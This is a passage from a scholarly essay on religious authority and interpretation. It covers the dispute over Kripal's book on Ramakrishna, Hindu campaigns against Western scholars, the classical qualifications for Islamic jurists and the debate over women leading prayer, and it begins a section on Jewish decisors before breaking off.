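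Some of the notes correct plain mistakes. Kripal has Ramakrishna "eat" mystical waters with the sound *habudubu*, but the Bengali idiom means struggling to keep afloat. Tyagananda compares this to translating "kick the bucket" word for word. One passage Kripal cites for Ramakrishna's views says nothing on the subject, and another is a song that somebody else was singing. A devotee whom Kripal calls a boy was, according to Tyagananda, a fifty-year-old accountant. His age matters because Kripal finds erotic feeling in the saint's attachment to young disciples.

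Elsewhere Kripal reports Ramakrishna's words roughly correctly but attributes his own idea to him. Ramakrishna once illustrated how strict a monk's rules are by remarking that worshippers may not offer Kali a goat with even a slight wound. Kripal interprets this as comparing sexual abstinence to the sacrifice of the goat, and connects the goat's severed head with castration.

Tyagananda also objects that Kripal translates a phrase for the holy image of Shiva in a temple as the god's "great limb". He adds that in a lifetime of worshipping Shiva, the lingam has never made him think of a penis, and that the same is true of millions of Hindus. Anyone who reads Bengali can check the translation. Tyagananda's account of his own worship is good evidence of what the lingam means to him, but weaker evidence of what it means to millions of others, since Shivesh Thakur had told BBC viewers that there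 was nothing wrong with seeing something sexual in it.

### Kripal's defence and the 2010 book

Kripal had already corrected some errors in the 1998 second edition, after another monk of the order, Swami Atmajnanananda, pointed them out. He also withdrew his claim that the order had suppressed an early biography of Ramakrishna, because the order had reprinted it the same summer *Kali's Child* appeared. He conceded further mistakes to Tyagananda, including some of the ages, but denied that any were deliberate or that they affected his thesis. He said many of the supposed errors were legitimate readings of words with several meanings.

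He had a fair point about the order's translation. In one vision Ramakrishna describes lotuses shaped like a *yoni*, the female organ, but Swami Nikhilananda's standard English version, from the 1940s, mentions only lotuses. The monks attributed such changes to Western decorum at the time. That is plausible, but readers who trusted the insider's translation still would not have known what Ramakrishna said.

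In 2010 Tyagananda and Pravrajika Vrajaprana, an American nun of the order, published a much longer reply, *Interpreting Ramakrishna*. William Page, a devotee who reviewed it, picks out an example from one of Kripal's later books. A Bengali source records that the young Swami Abhedananda used the doctrine that all things are one as an excuse for behaving badly. Kripal translated this as "immoral" and suspected some sexual practice. He had correctly recognised that the text reported a breach of a norm, but the breach was eating chicken, which Bengali Hindus of the time considered disgraceful.

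June McDaniel (2011), an American scholar who had interviewed Tantric practitioners in Bengal, reviewed the book and accepted most of its case. The practitioners she met cared far more about death than about sex, and their main ritual involved a corpse. But she thought Kripal was right that the order plays down Kali. Monks in Calcutta had told her several times that Ramakrishna's worship of the goddess was only a stage before he found Vedanta. She also noted that psychoanalytic writers had treated Catholic saints, Muhammad and the Buddha just as harshly, so prejudice against Hindus could not be the whole explanation.

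McDaniel blamed Kripal's adviser for not checking the sources. Another American scholar, Gerald Larson, thought Kripal should have shown the manuscript to one or two swamis and psychoanalysts, without letting them censor it. Vrajaprana had written in 2000 that a reader inside the tradition would have led Kripal to produce "a very different book". Kripal replied to Larson that he would have been too afraid to write the book if he had submitted it to the Mission. The fear was reasonable, given what followed. But a monk who has no power to stop publication can still read a draft and point out that the sin was eating chicken.

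### Mistranslation, method and offence

The objections to *Kali's Child* are of three kinds, which campaigners often ran together. One concerns the meaning of the Bengali text. Growing up with a language helps a reader notice a mistranslated idiom, and devotees had a motive, which the prize committee lacked, to check every reference. Outsiders could find these mistakes too. Jeanne Openshaw, a British scholar of Bengal, listed several in *The mystic and the rustic* (Times Higher Education, 1995), five years before Tyagananda's tract. For example, Kripal wrote that a devotee liked pictures of "men", but the Bengali word means human beings of either sex.

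Objections to psychoanalysis are different, because devotees do not learn from a lifetime of devotion to Ramakrishna whether Freud was right or whether anyone can analyse a man who died in 1886. Alan Roland, a psychoanalyst who had written on Asian cultures, was better placed to say that Freudian theory did not suit them. Being Indian does not settle the matter either, since the Indian psychoanalyst Sudhir Kakar had also applied psychoanalysis to Indian mystics. Taylor observes that the campaigners paid no attention to Kakar, and suspects that race was part of the reason.

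Taylor also argues that textual criticism can correct facts but not disprove an interpretation. This seems too generous to Kripal, who was making a claim about what caused one man's visions. Kripal connected one vision with Tantric rites that Ramakrishna performed under a female teacher, but the historian Amiya Prosad Sen pointed out that Ramakrishna had this vision before he first met her in 1861. If the dates are right, that part of Kripal's interpretation is wrong.

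Only devotees could report the offence they felt. Kripal said that he deeply regretted it but that it revealed no more about the historical Ramakrishna than the anger of pious Christians reveals about the historical Jesus. He was right about the history. Offence can still be a sign that a scholar has misdescribed what an image means to its worshippers, so the believer-endorsement test has some force here. S. N. Balagangadhara, an Indian philosopher, is himself critical of Western scholarship, but in *Why Insider/Outsider game is sterile* he denies that even here insiders have privileged access to what other people's experiences mean. A monk in Boston can report his own experience, but he has to infer what Ramakrishna felt, as Kripal did.

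Hindu practitioners are best placed to say when scholarship offends them or misunderstands a devotional meaning, and they are often the most likely to spot a mistranslation. But they need the same training as anyone else to judge its methods.

### Malhotra's essays and the Ganesha petition

Rajiv Malhotra, who had studied physics and computer science and worked in the software and telecom industries, founded the Infinity Foundation in 1995. In September 2002 he published an online essay on what he called "Wendy's Child Syndrome", after Wendy Doniger. He claimed that she and her followers projected their own psychological troubles onto Hinduism. He counted among them Sarah Caldwell, who had written a Freudian study of goddess worship in Kerala but had never been Doniger's student. He used her childhood abuse by a relative to dismiss her work as autobiography. Caldwell left academia that year,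 partly because of the pressure.

Malhotra's more serious argument, in *RISA Lila 1*, is that scholars who are outsiders to Hinduism are often insiders to Christianity, feminism or Marxism, and so are not neutral. The American Academy of Religion, with more than 10,000 members, had great influence over what Americans learned about India. This is a good reason to ask what such scholars overlook. But Malhotra's psychological guesses about them have the same weakness he found in their guesses about Ramakrishna.

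The essay also attacked Paul Courtright's *Ganesa* (1985), which had attracted little attention outside universities. Courtright, a professor at Emory University, suggested that the elephant-headed god's trunk could stand for a limp phallus. In October 2003 Hindu students in Louisiana started a petition demanding an apology and the book's withdrawal. It gathered 7,000 signatures within days, and some signatories called for Courtright's death. Malhotra distanced himself from the petition, and the organisers took it down in November. By then the Indian publisher, Motilal Banarsidass, had announced in newspaper advertisements that it was withdrawing the book. In 2004 Emory politely refused the demands of a Hindu delegation.

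Hindus disagreed about all of this. Chakravarthi Ram-Prasad, who taught Indian religions at a British university, wrote that many Hindus had publicly supported Courtright's right to his views and that countless others did not think the matter was serious. He was also irritated by Western academics who resented being questioned about another culture.

### Violence, courts and publishers in India

James Laine's *Shivaji* (2003) is about a seventeenth-century king who is a hero in the state of Maharashtra. Laine, an American historian of religion, mentioned a local joke that the king's guardian was his real father. Oxford University Press withdrew the book in India that November. On 5 January 2004 about 150 members of the Sambhaji Brigade ransacked the Bhandarkar Institute in Pune, where Laine had done research, and damaged manuscripts and other objects. The state government then banned the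 book. The Bombay High Court struck down the ban in 2007, and India's Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2010.

The Brigade represents the Maratha caste and is hostile to Brahmins, whom it associated with the institute, so the attack was also part of a quarrel between Indian castes over who had the right to tell Shivaji's story. Laine was in Minnesota at the time, and the attack damaged a library that Indian scholars had built up over decades.

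Doniger wrote *The Hindus* (2009) to give women and low castes a larger place in a history that Brahmin texts had dominated. Shiksha Bachao Andolan, a campaign group led by the retired headmaster Dinanath Batra, filed a legal complaint over the book in 2011. Chopra's *SN Balagangadhara and Rajiv Malhotra on Reversing the Gaze* (2014) records that Penguin India settled out of court and in February 2014 announced it would withdraw and destroy its copies. No judge had ruled the book unlawful, and another Indian publisher reissued it in 2015.

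In 2016, more than 130 Indian academics petitioned the Murty family to remove Sheldon Pollock, a Sanskrit scholar at Columbia University, as general editor of a series of translated Indian classics that the family funded. They said he lacked respect for Indian civilisation, and objected to statements he had signed criticising the Indian government. Rohan Murty refused, and Pollock remained general editor.

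### Who speaks for Hindus in California

In 2005, when California was reviewing its school history textbooks, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation proposed changes to the chapters on ancient India. One change would have replaced a statement that men had many more rights than women with a statement that men and women had different duties and rights. Michael Witzel, a Sanskrit scholar at Harvard, and dozens of colleagues wrote to the state's Board of Education to object.

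Organisations of Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable, also objected. They feared that the changes would play down what caste had done to Dalits. Many Dalits were Hindus or came from Hindu families, so the board could not satisfy "the Hindu community" by doing what the two foundations asked.

In March 2006 the board rejected many of the disputed changes, and the Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, sued. A judge found that the board had broken procedural rules but let the textbooks stand, so each side could fairly claim a partial victory. Doniger later called the lawsuit a win for scholars, but a letter in The New York Review of Books disputed this.

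The argument returned in 2016, when California revised its teaching guidelines. A group of scholars wanted some references to ancient India changed to "South Asia", and Hindu groups campaigned against the change as an erasure of India. A coalition that included Dalits, Sikhs and Muslims opposed Hindu groups' requests on caste. The guidelines adopted that July kept "India" in most of the disputed places and still covered caste.

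### Houston and after

Later campaigns have more often alleged discrimination. In 2021 the Hindu American Foundation filed a federal civil rights complaint against the University of Pennsylvania over a conference on Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported the foundation's concern that speakers had equated Hindutva with Hinduism. Faculty members answered that a few had done so and that other panellists had strongly disputed the comparison.

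In March 2025 Vasant Bhatt, a political science student at the University of Houston, complained about an online course called "Lived Hindu Religion". AsAmNews' *Hinduphobia row erupts at Houston University* (2025) reports that he said the professor, Aaron Ullrey, presented Hinduism as a "colonial construct" and called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a Hindu fundamentalist. The Tribune's *University of Houston defends academic freedom amid controversy over Hinduism course* reports that the dean and the director of religious studies reviewed the complaint, and the university defended the course. On 28 April Vijendra Agarwal (2025) filed a second complaint, asking for an independent review.

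Bhatt's two examples need different answers. Historians disagree about whether colonial rule created "Hinduism" as a single religion, and a student may reasonably ask to hear more than one side. Whether Modi is a fundamentalist depends on what the word means and on his politics, and a Hindu student has no special authority on either.

Some groups now go directly to schoolteachers. In October 2026 the Hindu Parents Network said it had sponsored a session at a New Jersey conference attended by about 200 teachers. Prokerala's *Hindu American parents push US teachers to rethink how Hinduism is taught* (2026) reports that the group had begun work with six more school districts that year.

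### Power and religious authority

Malhotra and his allies were right that the two sides were unequal in American universities. *The Most Versatile of Mystics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that few scholars of religion there had grown up Hindu. Most academics who praised *Kali's Child* could not read Bengali. Professors also decided which books won prizes and which criticisms were taken seriously. Many of the errors in *Kali's Child* got a proper hearing only because a monk with no academic post raised them.

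In India the campaigners often had the advantage. Publishers there have to consider a criminal law against outraging religious feelings, and sometimes crowds of protesters. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Kali's Child at 30* (2025) recalls book burnings and Kripal's inability to travel to the country. Lack of influence over an American prize committee is a good argument for more Hindu scholars and for readers who know the language, but it does not justify threatening an author or destroying books that other Hindus might want to read.

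Most of the campaigners were lay people. Vishal Agarwal and Kalavai Venkat, who wrote a long critique of Courtright, were an engineer and a consultant, and Batra had run schools. None of them held a religious office that gave them standing to speak for Hindus, and no single office in Hinduism gives anyone that standing. In *Rajiv Malhotra On Where His Work Fits Within The Hindu Tradition*, an interviewer asked Malhotra whether he meant to replace gurus and the heads of traditional lineages, and he said he could not imagine how anyone would.

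Malhotra also faced criticism from Hindus with more traditional learning. R. Ganesh, a Bangalore scholar who composes Sanskrit verse, attacked Malhotra's book on Pollock. Pragyata's *Clearing the air* prints Malhotra's reply that people should judge him as they would a chief executive, not as a narrow subject specialist. That may fairly describe a campaign leader, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer his reading of a Sanskrit text. Anantanand Rambachan, a Hindu professor whom Malhotra had listed among the makers of a myth about modern Hinduism, published a rebuttal, *Untangling The False Knots In Rajiv Malhotra’s Indra’s Net*.

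Tyagananda was the main exception, since he held a recognised office as a monk and the Ramakrishna Order's minister in Boston. That office gave him authority among Ramakrishna's followers but not over Hindus in general. The order had at first avoided the dispute, partly because it feared giving Kripal more publicity. In his 2001 address to the American Academy of Religion, Tyagananda defended both sides' right to express themselves.

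## Who is qualified to interpret Islamic law

Sunni Islam has no single office that speaks for all its adherents, but its jurists have written detailed rules on who may interpret the law. A Muslim with a question takes it to a mufti, who answers with a legal opinion called a fatwa. Unlike a judge's sentence, a fatwa is not enforceable, and the questioner can usually ask another mufti. A fatwa's influence therefore depends heavily on whether people accept the person who issued it as a mufti.

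### Al-Ghazālī's conditions

*Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, a translated chapter of the manual *al-Mustasfa* by the Persian jurist and theologian al-Ghazālī (d. 1111), sets out what a mujtahid has to know. In al-Ghazālī's view, a mujtahid needs only the five hundred or so verses of the Qur'an that bear on law, and he need not memorise them if he can find them. (Other jurists counted 364, or only 150.) He also needs the legal hadiths, which report what Muhammad said and did, but owning a corrected collection is enough. Finally, he must know where jurists have reached consensus, so that he does not contradict it.

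The fourth source is reason, by which al-Ghazālī means the presumption that people are free of a duty until a text, or an analogy with a text, imposes it. Many other manuals list analogy as the fourth source instead.

A mujtahid must also know how proofs work, and enough Arabic to distinguish a literal statement from a figurative one and a general rule from a particular one. He must know which verses and hadiths later ones have replaced, and which transmitters of hadith are reliable, though he may trust the famous collectors' judgment of the transmitters. Al-Ghazālī does not require training in theology. He also thinks a scholar can be a mujtahid in inheritance law alone. He recalls that Malik, founder of one of the Sunni schools, was asked forty questions and answered "I don't know" to thirty-six.

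The remaining conditions concern the mufti's character and faith. He must be upright, or nobody may rely on his fatwas, though al-Ghazālī adds that a sinner's reasoning may still be sound and that the sinner may act on it himself. A mufti must also be a Muslim, so a Christian professor of Islamic law could have all the learning on al-Ghazālī's list and still be unable to give a Muslim a fatwa. In Raz's terms, the professor could only offer a detached statement of what the law requires.

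Al-Ghazālī allows ijtihad only where the texts give no definitive proof. A qualified jurist does not sin by getting such a question wrong, but he does sin by denying a settled duty, such as praying five times a day. Jurists who disagree about a ruling therefore often disagree first about whether it is open to ijtihad.

### Ranks of mufti, and how to follow one

Most muftis never claimed to be mujtahids in the full sense. Hallaq (2001), in *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*, describes how the jurists of Tangier, who disagreed about a mufti's qualifications, wrote to Ibn Rushd of Cordoba shortly before he died in 1126. He answered that people who had merely memorised Malik's rulings could use them only for themselves. Those who could tell the Maliki school's sound rulings from its weak ones could give opinions within the school, and only those who could reason from the revealed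 texts could answer new questions. A man belonged to this last group only if he judged himself qualified and other specialists agreed.

About a century later Ibn al-Salah, a jurist of the Shafi'i school in Damascus, drew up a longer scale, which Hallaq sets out in detail:

| Rank | What the mufti does |
|---|---|
| Independent | Derives law from the sources and follows nobody. Ibn al-Salah thought such jurists had died out |
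| Affiliated, first type | Has much the same abilities, but uses a school founder's methods because they convince him |
| Affiliated, second type | Works out new cases from the founder's principles and accepts the founder's existing rulings |
| Affiliated, third type | Defends and refines the school's doctrine, and infers new rulings from solved cases |
| Affiliated, fourth type | Transmits the school's doctrine and extends it only to close parallels |
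| Informal fifth type | Has studied a law book or two, and may relay an identical case if the town has nobody better |

Ibn al-Salah insisted that a mufti who only follows a school should not present its rulings as his own but should say, "The opinion of Shafi'i is such and such." The tradition thus accepted this kind of reporting but ranked it below deciding a new case. A university scholar can report a school's opinion just as well, often with better manuscripts.

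An aspiring mufti traditionally showed his qualifications with an *ijaza*, a licence from a teacher. Some ijazas permitted a student to pass on a particular book, and others to teach law and issue fatwas. Because a teacher rather than an institution issued the licence, its value depended on who had signed it and who had taught the signer. Some teachers gave small children licences to pass on books, so an ijaza was not always proof of competence. Today universities such as al-Azhar in Cairo award degrees in Islamic law and many governments appoint muftis, but students still seek ijazas. A doctorate in Islamic studies certifies research, and its examiners may be non-Muslims.

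Accepting a jurist's opinion without asking for the proof is called *taqlid*. Reformers often use the word as an insult, but the practice has a reasonable defence. In *Taqlid reply to ibn Qayyim*, Kiranawi argues against ibn Qayyim, a fourteenth-century critic, that people differ in ability, that the Prophet's companions did not require converts to become mujtahids, and that requiring ijtihad of everyone would not serve human welfare. In Raz's terms, this is a case for letting someone better placed decide.

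Taqlid, or "imitation," still leaves followers some choice. Ibn Rushd held that a follower who faces conflicting opinions may adopt whichever seems suitable, look for the most learned jurist, or choose the strictest opinion to be safe.

Twelver Shi'i Islam, the largest Shi'i branch, usually requires the second of these. In its dominant school, a believer who is not a mujtahid must follow one or act cautiously enough to satisfy every serious opinion. Most of its jurists add that he should choose the most learned mujtahid alive, relying on trustworthy experts or general reputation if he cannot judge for himself. When that jurist dies, his followers must turn to a living one, who may allow them to keep following the dead jurist's rulings. Experts disagree about who is the most learned, so several grand ayatollahs have large followings.

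### The Amman Message

In 2005 King Abdullah II of Jordan tried to get Muslim scholars to agree on who may issue fatwas. He first put the question to 24 senior scholars, including the Shi'i Ayatollah Sistani and the Sunni jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi. That July he gathered 200 scholars from 50 countries, who recognised eight schools of law. In the third point of the Amman Message, they declared that no one may issue a fatwa without the qualifications his school sets, or without following the schools' methodology. They also said that no one may claim unlimited ijtihad and found a new school. Another version of the Amman Message forbids a "new opinion" instead of a new school. This is much stricter, because jurists need new opinions whenever a new medical treatment appears.

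The organisers were mainly worried about militants. The Pluralism Project's *Landmark Meeting of Muslim Scholars Acts to Limit Fatwas* (2005) carries an Associated Press report that the rule was meant to weaken statements by fighters in Iraq who ordained violence. The rule gave ordinary Muslims a good reason to ignore these men, but the militants had never accepted the scholars' authority and had no reason to accept it now. The rule also excludes some peaceful reformers, because a professor who proposes a new way of deriving law from the Qur'an breaks it as clearly as a militia commander who quotes one verse.

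### Reformers and their methods

Fazlur Rahman, a Pakistani scholar with an Oxford doctorate, proposed a two-step method of interpretation in *Islam and Modernity* (1982). Interpreters first work out what situation a verse addressed and what moral aim lay behind it, then ask how to achieve that aim today. For example, the Qur'an lets a man marry up to four wives if he can treat them equally, but elsewhere says that men will never manage to. Rahman concluded that the aim was justice and that the Qur'an pointed towards monogamy.

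A historian could do much of the first step, whatever their own beliefs. The second is harder to control, because one rule can serve several aims, and two interpreters who agree on all the history could still derive different laws. Under Qur'anic inheritance law, for example, a daughter receives half of her brother's share. If the aim was to secure property for women who had little, equal shares might now serve it better. If it was to give more to the child who has to support the family, the old shares might still be right wherever sons have that duty.

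Rahman directed Pakistan's state institute for Islamic research in the 1960s. In a 1966 book he wrote that the Qur'an was entirely the word of God and, in an ordinary sense, also entirely Muhammad's. Religious parties organised protests, which also suited opponents of the president who had appointed him. He resigned in 1968, moved to the United States and later taught at the University of Chicago.

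Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd, who taught Arabic at Cairo University, studied the Qur'an as a text revealed by God but expressed in the language and ideas of seventh-century Arabia. After a colleague condemned his work in a promotion review, a group of lawyers asked a court to dissolve his marriage, arguing that he was an apostate and that a Muslim woman cannot have a non-Muslim husband. The first court rejected the case, but in June 1995 the Cairo Court of Appeal ruled for the lawyers, holding that he had denied clear Qur'anic teachings. The highest appeal court agreed the following year. Abu Zayd always said that he was a Muslim. He and his wife, Ibtihal Younis, left for the Netherlands, where he taught at Leiden.

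The Egyptian judges who declared Abu Zayd an apostate had not shown that he misread any Arabic. But since a mufti has to be a Muslim, a critic who gets a scholar declared an apostate no longer needs to answer his arguments. The first point of the Amman Message forbids such declarations against anyone who accepts the basic beliefs and duties of Islam. It makes an exception for people who deny a "necessarily self-evident tenet of religion", which is close to what the judges had accused Abu Zayd of doing.

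Abdolkarim Soroush, an Iranian philosopher who trained in pharmacology, criticized the clergy as a profession. He argued around 1990 that religion comes from God but that all knowledge of it is human and changes with the rest of human knowledge. Jurists had long admitted that their rulings might be wrong, but Soroush's conclusion that philosophers and scientists could also correct them was less welcome. In 1995 he added that clerics who earn their living from religion have an interest in defending whatever pays them. Vigilantes broke up several of his lectures. Clerics' financial interest is a good reason to check what they say, but professors also depend on institutions and donors.

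In *Radical Reform* (2009), Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss writer on Islam, proposed that fatwa councils include scholars of context, such as doctors and economists, who would decide as equals with scholars of texts. Councils already consulted doctors. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, heard medical evidence and accepted that a person whose brain has irreversibly stopped working is legally dead, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. The doctors described the condition, and the jurists decided what it meant in law. Under Ramadan's proposal, the doctors would share in that decision. This would probably make some fatwas better informed, but joining a council would not give a doctor the qualifications al-Ghazālī required for interpreting the law.

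*Fatwa in the Age of Digital Transformation* more cautiously proposes adding a "collective institutional mujtahid" to the traditional ranks, so that a group could hold qualifications that no single member has.

Kecia Ali, an American scholar of Islam, thinks many reformers underestimate how closely the old rules fit together. In *Sexual Ethics and Islam* (2006) and later work, she showed that early jurists treated marriage partly as a man's acquisition of control over his wife's sexuality in return for a dower, and often argued by analogy with slavery. Because the husband had acquired this control, only he could give it up at will, so he could divorce his wife on his own, while she normally needed his consent or a judge. In 2000 Egypt let a wife obtain a divorce without her husband's agreement if she returned the dower. The government could cite a hadith in which Muhammad told a man to take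 back the garden he had given his wife and release her. Ali's research suggests that such changes help women without altering the idea of marriage that made them necessary. A judge can't use her research to determine what the law now is, but it does show that anyone who wants equality in marriage will have to rethink that idea as well as the rules of divorce.

### When a jurist becomes authoritarian

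Abou El Fadl studied Islamic law in Egypt and Kuwait and teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Speaking in God's Name* (2001), he argues that people need authoritative jurists, but that a jurist becomes authoritarian when he treats his own reading as God's will and closes the text to other readings. Abou El Fadl tests for this with five conditions for a jurist's authority. The jurist must be honest, neither hiding evidence nor pretending to be certain; diligent, searching as hard as he can; comprehensive, considering the texts that count against him; reasonable, rejecting readings that the texts cannot support; and self-restrained, remembering that he only represents God.

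A fully licensed state mufti could fail this test. In the book review *Khaled Abou El Fadl*, Duderija (2009) reports Abou El Fadl's charge that many contemporary jurists select or suppress evidence and do not disclose the assumptions behind their rulings, especially in fatwas about women. Duderija admires Abou El Fadl's book but finds no systematic moral theory in it, and fears that only academics will listen. The lack of a theory matters most when judging whether a reading is reasonable, because jurists who disagree about a verse usually also disagree about which readings are reasonable.

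Abou El Fadl also wants to let moral and historical knowledge develop. In *The Epistemology of the Truth in Modern Islam* (2015), he rejects the idea that God meant to hold Muslims to a seventh-century way of knowing forever. His opponents answer that a conclusion reached without an accepted method is only an opinion, however honest and learned its author. A dispute over who may lead prayers illustrates both positions.

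### Whether a woman may lead men in prayer

On 18 March 2005, amina wadud, an American professor of Islamic studies who writes her name in lower case, gave the sermon and led about a hundred men and women in Friday prayer in New York. She argues in *Inside the Gender Jihad* that because God alone is supreme, no person may stand above another, so men and women must be equals in worship and marriage. The prayer inspired some Muslims and led others to send death threats, according to *Carla Power's The Lady Imam argues Amina Wadud is far more than* (2026), a New Arab interview about a new biography of wadud.

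IslamiCity's *Woman Imam Leading Men and Women in Salat* opposes women leading mixed prayer but accepts that many women are fully qualified to issue fatwas, so the dispute was not about whether women can be jurists.

Within three weeks an editor had compiled *A Collection of Fatwas and Legal Opinion* (2005), with ten opinions from jurists, imams and academics, and said they represented a consensus. One contributor, the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America, wrote that being male was "undisputedly" a condition for leading any congregation that includes men. But another, Ali Jumu'a, then the mufti of Egypt, named al-Tabari, Abu Thawr, al-Muzani and Ibn Arabi as scholars who had allowed a woman to lead men in unscheduled prayers. Both agreed that no jurist had allowed a woman to lead the Friday prayer. So the assembly may be right about the New York prayer, but it was wrong to call the wider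 rule undisputed.

*Contextualizing Arguments about Female Ritual Leadership (Women Imāms) in Classical Islamic Sources* (2011) supports part of each side's case. Three ninth-century scholars did not consider a man's prayer invalid if a woman led it, but the article treats their arguments as evidence of legal theory, not of what women actually did.

Both sides also cite a hadith in which Muhammad told Umm Waraqa, a woman who knew the Qur'an well, to lead her *dar* in prayer. Nevin Reda, a defender of the New York prayer, took the word to mean her neighbourhood. Hina Azam, a specialist in Islamic law, answered that another version has *bayt*, which means a house or a room in one. The American imam Zaid Shakir pointed out that scholars knew nothing about the reliability of one of the hadith's transmitters. Yet al-Qaradawi, who opposed the prayer, conceded that no text explicitly bars women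 from leading men except one hadith, which is extremely weak.

An Arabist of any religion could check all these claims. But even if everyone accepted the results, they would still disagree about what to do when the texts are inconclusive.

The adviser of a small group of Muslim students wrote to Abou El Fadl to ask who should lead their Friday prayers. The young man who led them was about to graduate, and the most knowledgeable students left would be three girls. Search for Beauty's *Fatwa* (2010) prints his answer. He granted that the vast majority of jurists excluded women from leading men, and that every school had done so since the fourth Islamic century. But he thought this rested more on custom and agreement among men than on texts. He argued that such an exclusion would need strong evidence, and that without it the community should benefit from whoever knows most. He concluded that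 a girl could lead, with the boys standing to the side instead of behind her.

Azam starts from the opposite presumption. In trade or politics, jurists allow whatever the texts do not forbid, but in worship they forbid whatever the texts do not authorise, because people cannot know why God chose one form of prayer over another. She had no personal objection to women leading the Friday prayer and had often wished for it, but she says that "wishful thinking is not a sound methodology." In her view, reformers may reject the classical method if they explain why it fails and offer a better one. This is fairer than the Amman Message's demand because it leaves reformers a way to succeed. A reply on Patheos notes that her case and Shakir's both depend partly on the lack of a clear permission.

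By his own test, Abou El Fadl did well on honesty and self-restraint. He disclosed the majority view, admitted that he might be wrong and told the adviser to follow his conscience. He did less well on comprehensiveness, because he did not discuss the special presumption about worship, which his critics considered decisive. He may also have made a mistake that any historian could have caught, because he named al-Thawri among the early jurists who permitted the practice, whereas the collection lists Abu Thawr, a later scholar with a similar name.

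Defenders of the old rule against women leading men in prayer also disagreed about their reasons. Al-Qaradawi thought a woman's body would distract the men behind her. The Pluralism Project's *Amina Wadud (2005)* records Abou El Fadl's reply to this kind of argument, that the Prophet's wife A'isha once slept beside him while he led prayers. Mohammad Fadel, a lawyer with a doctorate in Islamic studies, did not need al-Qaradawi's reason because he regarded rules of worship as arbitrary. He argued that the Prophet had a duty to correct mistakes about prayer, that learned women lived around him, and that he left them in the congregation. A secular historian can check whether such women existed but cannot determine what duties God gave the Prophet.

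Academics took both sides, so the dispute was not between academics and clergy. Jonathan Brown, a Muslim convert and professor at Georgetown University, questioned the claim of consensus in *Misquoting Muhammad* (2014). A writer on IslamQA replied that Brown had broken the rules of hadith study and law.

Even one mufti's position can be hard to establish. Juma Circle's *Shaykh Ali Gomaa Approves of Woman-led Prayer* claims that Ali Jumu'a ("Gomaa" in the title) wrote his 2005 prohibition of woman-led prayer under pressure and later returned to his earlier view that communities may have it if they want it. Juma Circle campaigns for the practice, so its account needs confirming, but anyone who cites "the mufti of Egypt" should at least give the date of the opinion.

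When a student group planned for a woman to lead a mixed Friday prayer, the two boys in the group were hesitant, and the graduating prayer leader thought the plan gravely sinful. Muhammad Afifi, a Shafi'i jurist in Oxford, holds that everyone present at such a prayer must make it up with the ordinary noon prayer. A student who follows Afifi would therefore have to pray again, while one who relies on Abou El Fadl would not.

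## Rabbinic decisors and academic Jewish studies

Judaism, like Sunni Islam, has no single office that settles its law for everyone. A Jew with a question takes it to a rabbi, and a rabbi who finds it too hard asks one of the poskim, or decisors.

Ordination does not make anyone a posek (decisor). In the Talmud's account, ordination passed from teacher to student in a line that began with Moses, and it gave judges special powers, such as imposing certain fines. That line ended in late antiquity, and an attempt to restart it in Safed in 1538 failed after rabbis in Jerusalem objected. In modern ordination, a teacher or a yeshiva (a Talmudic academy) examines a student, often on the dietary laws and a few other subjects, and certifies him as competent to rule on them.

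Moshe Feinstein, the leading Orthodox decisor in America for much of the twentieth century, told *The New York Times* in 1975 that nobody can wake up one morning and decide to be an expert on answers, and that people gradually accept someone as they see that one answer after another is good. Abraham Isaiah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, never served as a communal rabbi. In 1933 he settled in Bnei Brak, then a hamlet near Tel Aviv. Penn Libraries describe him as still the figurehead of Bnei Brak's strictly Orthodox community more than fifty years after his death.

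Poskim publish many of their answers as responsa, letters in which they set out the sources, argue from them and reach a ruling. Other rabbis can examine the argument and reject it.

The doctrine of *da'at Torah* ("Torah view") extends great scholars' authority to elections and other matters that no code covers. Katz (1994), in *Da'at Torah*, notes that the phrase occurs once in the Babylonian Talmud, where it means a documented legal decision as opposed to a scholar's own opinion. It now means a pronouncement based on the scholar's general prestige, which is nearly the reverse. In an essay translated into English, Lichtenstein (2024), an American-trained head of an Israeli yeshiva, treats it as a question of fact whether great learning in Torah makes someone an expert in every field. Believers in the doctrine cite a verse promising that God reveals his secrets to those who fear him. The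 history of the phrase cannot refute them, but it weakens any claim that Jews have always used the phrase this way.

The doctrine of da’at Torah is less absolute in practice than speeches about it suggest. Blau (2015), in *Daas Torah Revisited*, observes that no Orthodox group lets rabbis decide everything. Shafran, in *What Da’at Torah Really Means*, quotes Norman Lamm, the long-time president of Yeshiva University in New York, as saying that his institution did not operate on the concept and accepted no principle of infallibility.

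### A history of the Mishnah

The academic study of Judaism began in Germany, where young Jews founded a society for it in Berlin in 1819. Zacharias Frankel, who headed the rabbinical seminary in Breslau, was both a rabbi and a critical historian. In 1859 he published a Hebrew history of the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, and described how generations of sages had developed the law. Some of that law carries the label "given to Moses at Sinai". Frankel cited a medieval rabbi, Asher ben Yehiel, who had explained that the label sometimes means only that a law is as certain as if Moses had received it.

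Samson Raphael Hirsch, the leading Orthodox rabbi in Frankfurt, published a series of attacks on the book in his journal from 1861. He demanded to know whether Frankel believed that God had given the oral law at Sinai along with the written law. Frankel's short public reply did not satisfy him. Hirsch feared that if sages had made the law, later rabbis could unmake it. That does not follow, since Jews also obey many laws that everyone agrees are rabbinic. But a law's origin can matter in practice, because rabbis decide doubtful cases more strictly when the law comes from Sinai.

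David Zvi Hoffmann (1843–1921) taught for a time at Hirsch's school, and Hirsch disapproved of his doctoral work too. Hoffmann later headed the Orthodox rabbinical seminary in Berlin. He used differences in terminology and method to divide the early rabbinic commentaries on biblical law between two ancient schools. He did not apply such criticism to the Pentateuch, and wrote that his faith ruled out any author but Moses. His scholarship did not damage his standing as a decisor. *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, a survey of modern rulings, cites one of his responsa as the earliest discussion of a question about a sale that might help someone to sin.

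### Whether a newly found manuscript can change the law

Historians and decisors both work from old texts, so their methods conflict most directly when someone finds a better copy. A manuscript might show, for example, that a rule observant Jews have kept for centuries rests on a misreading.

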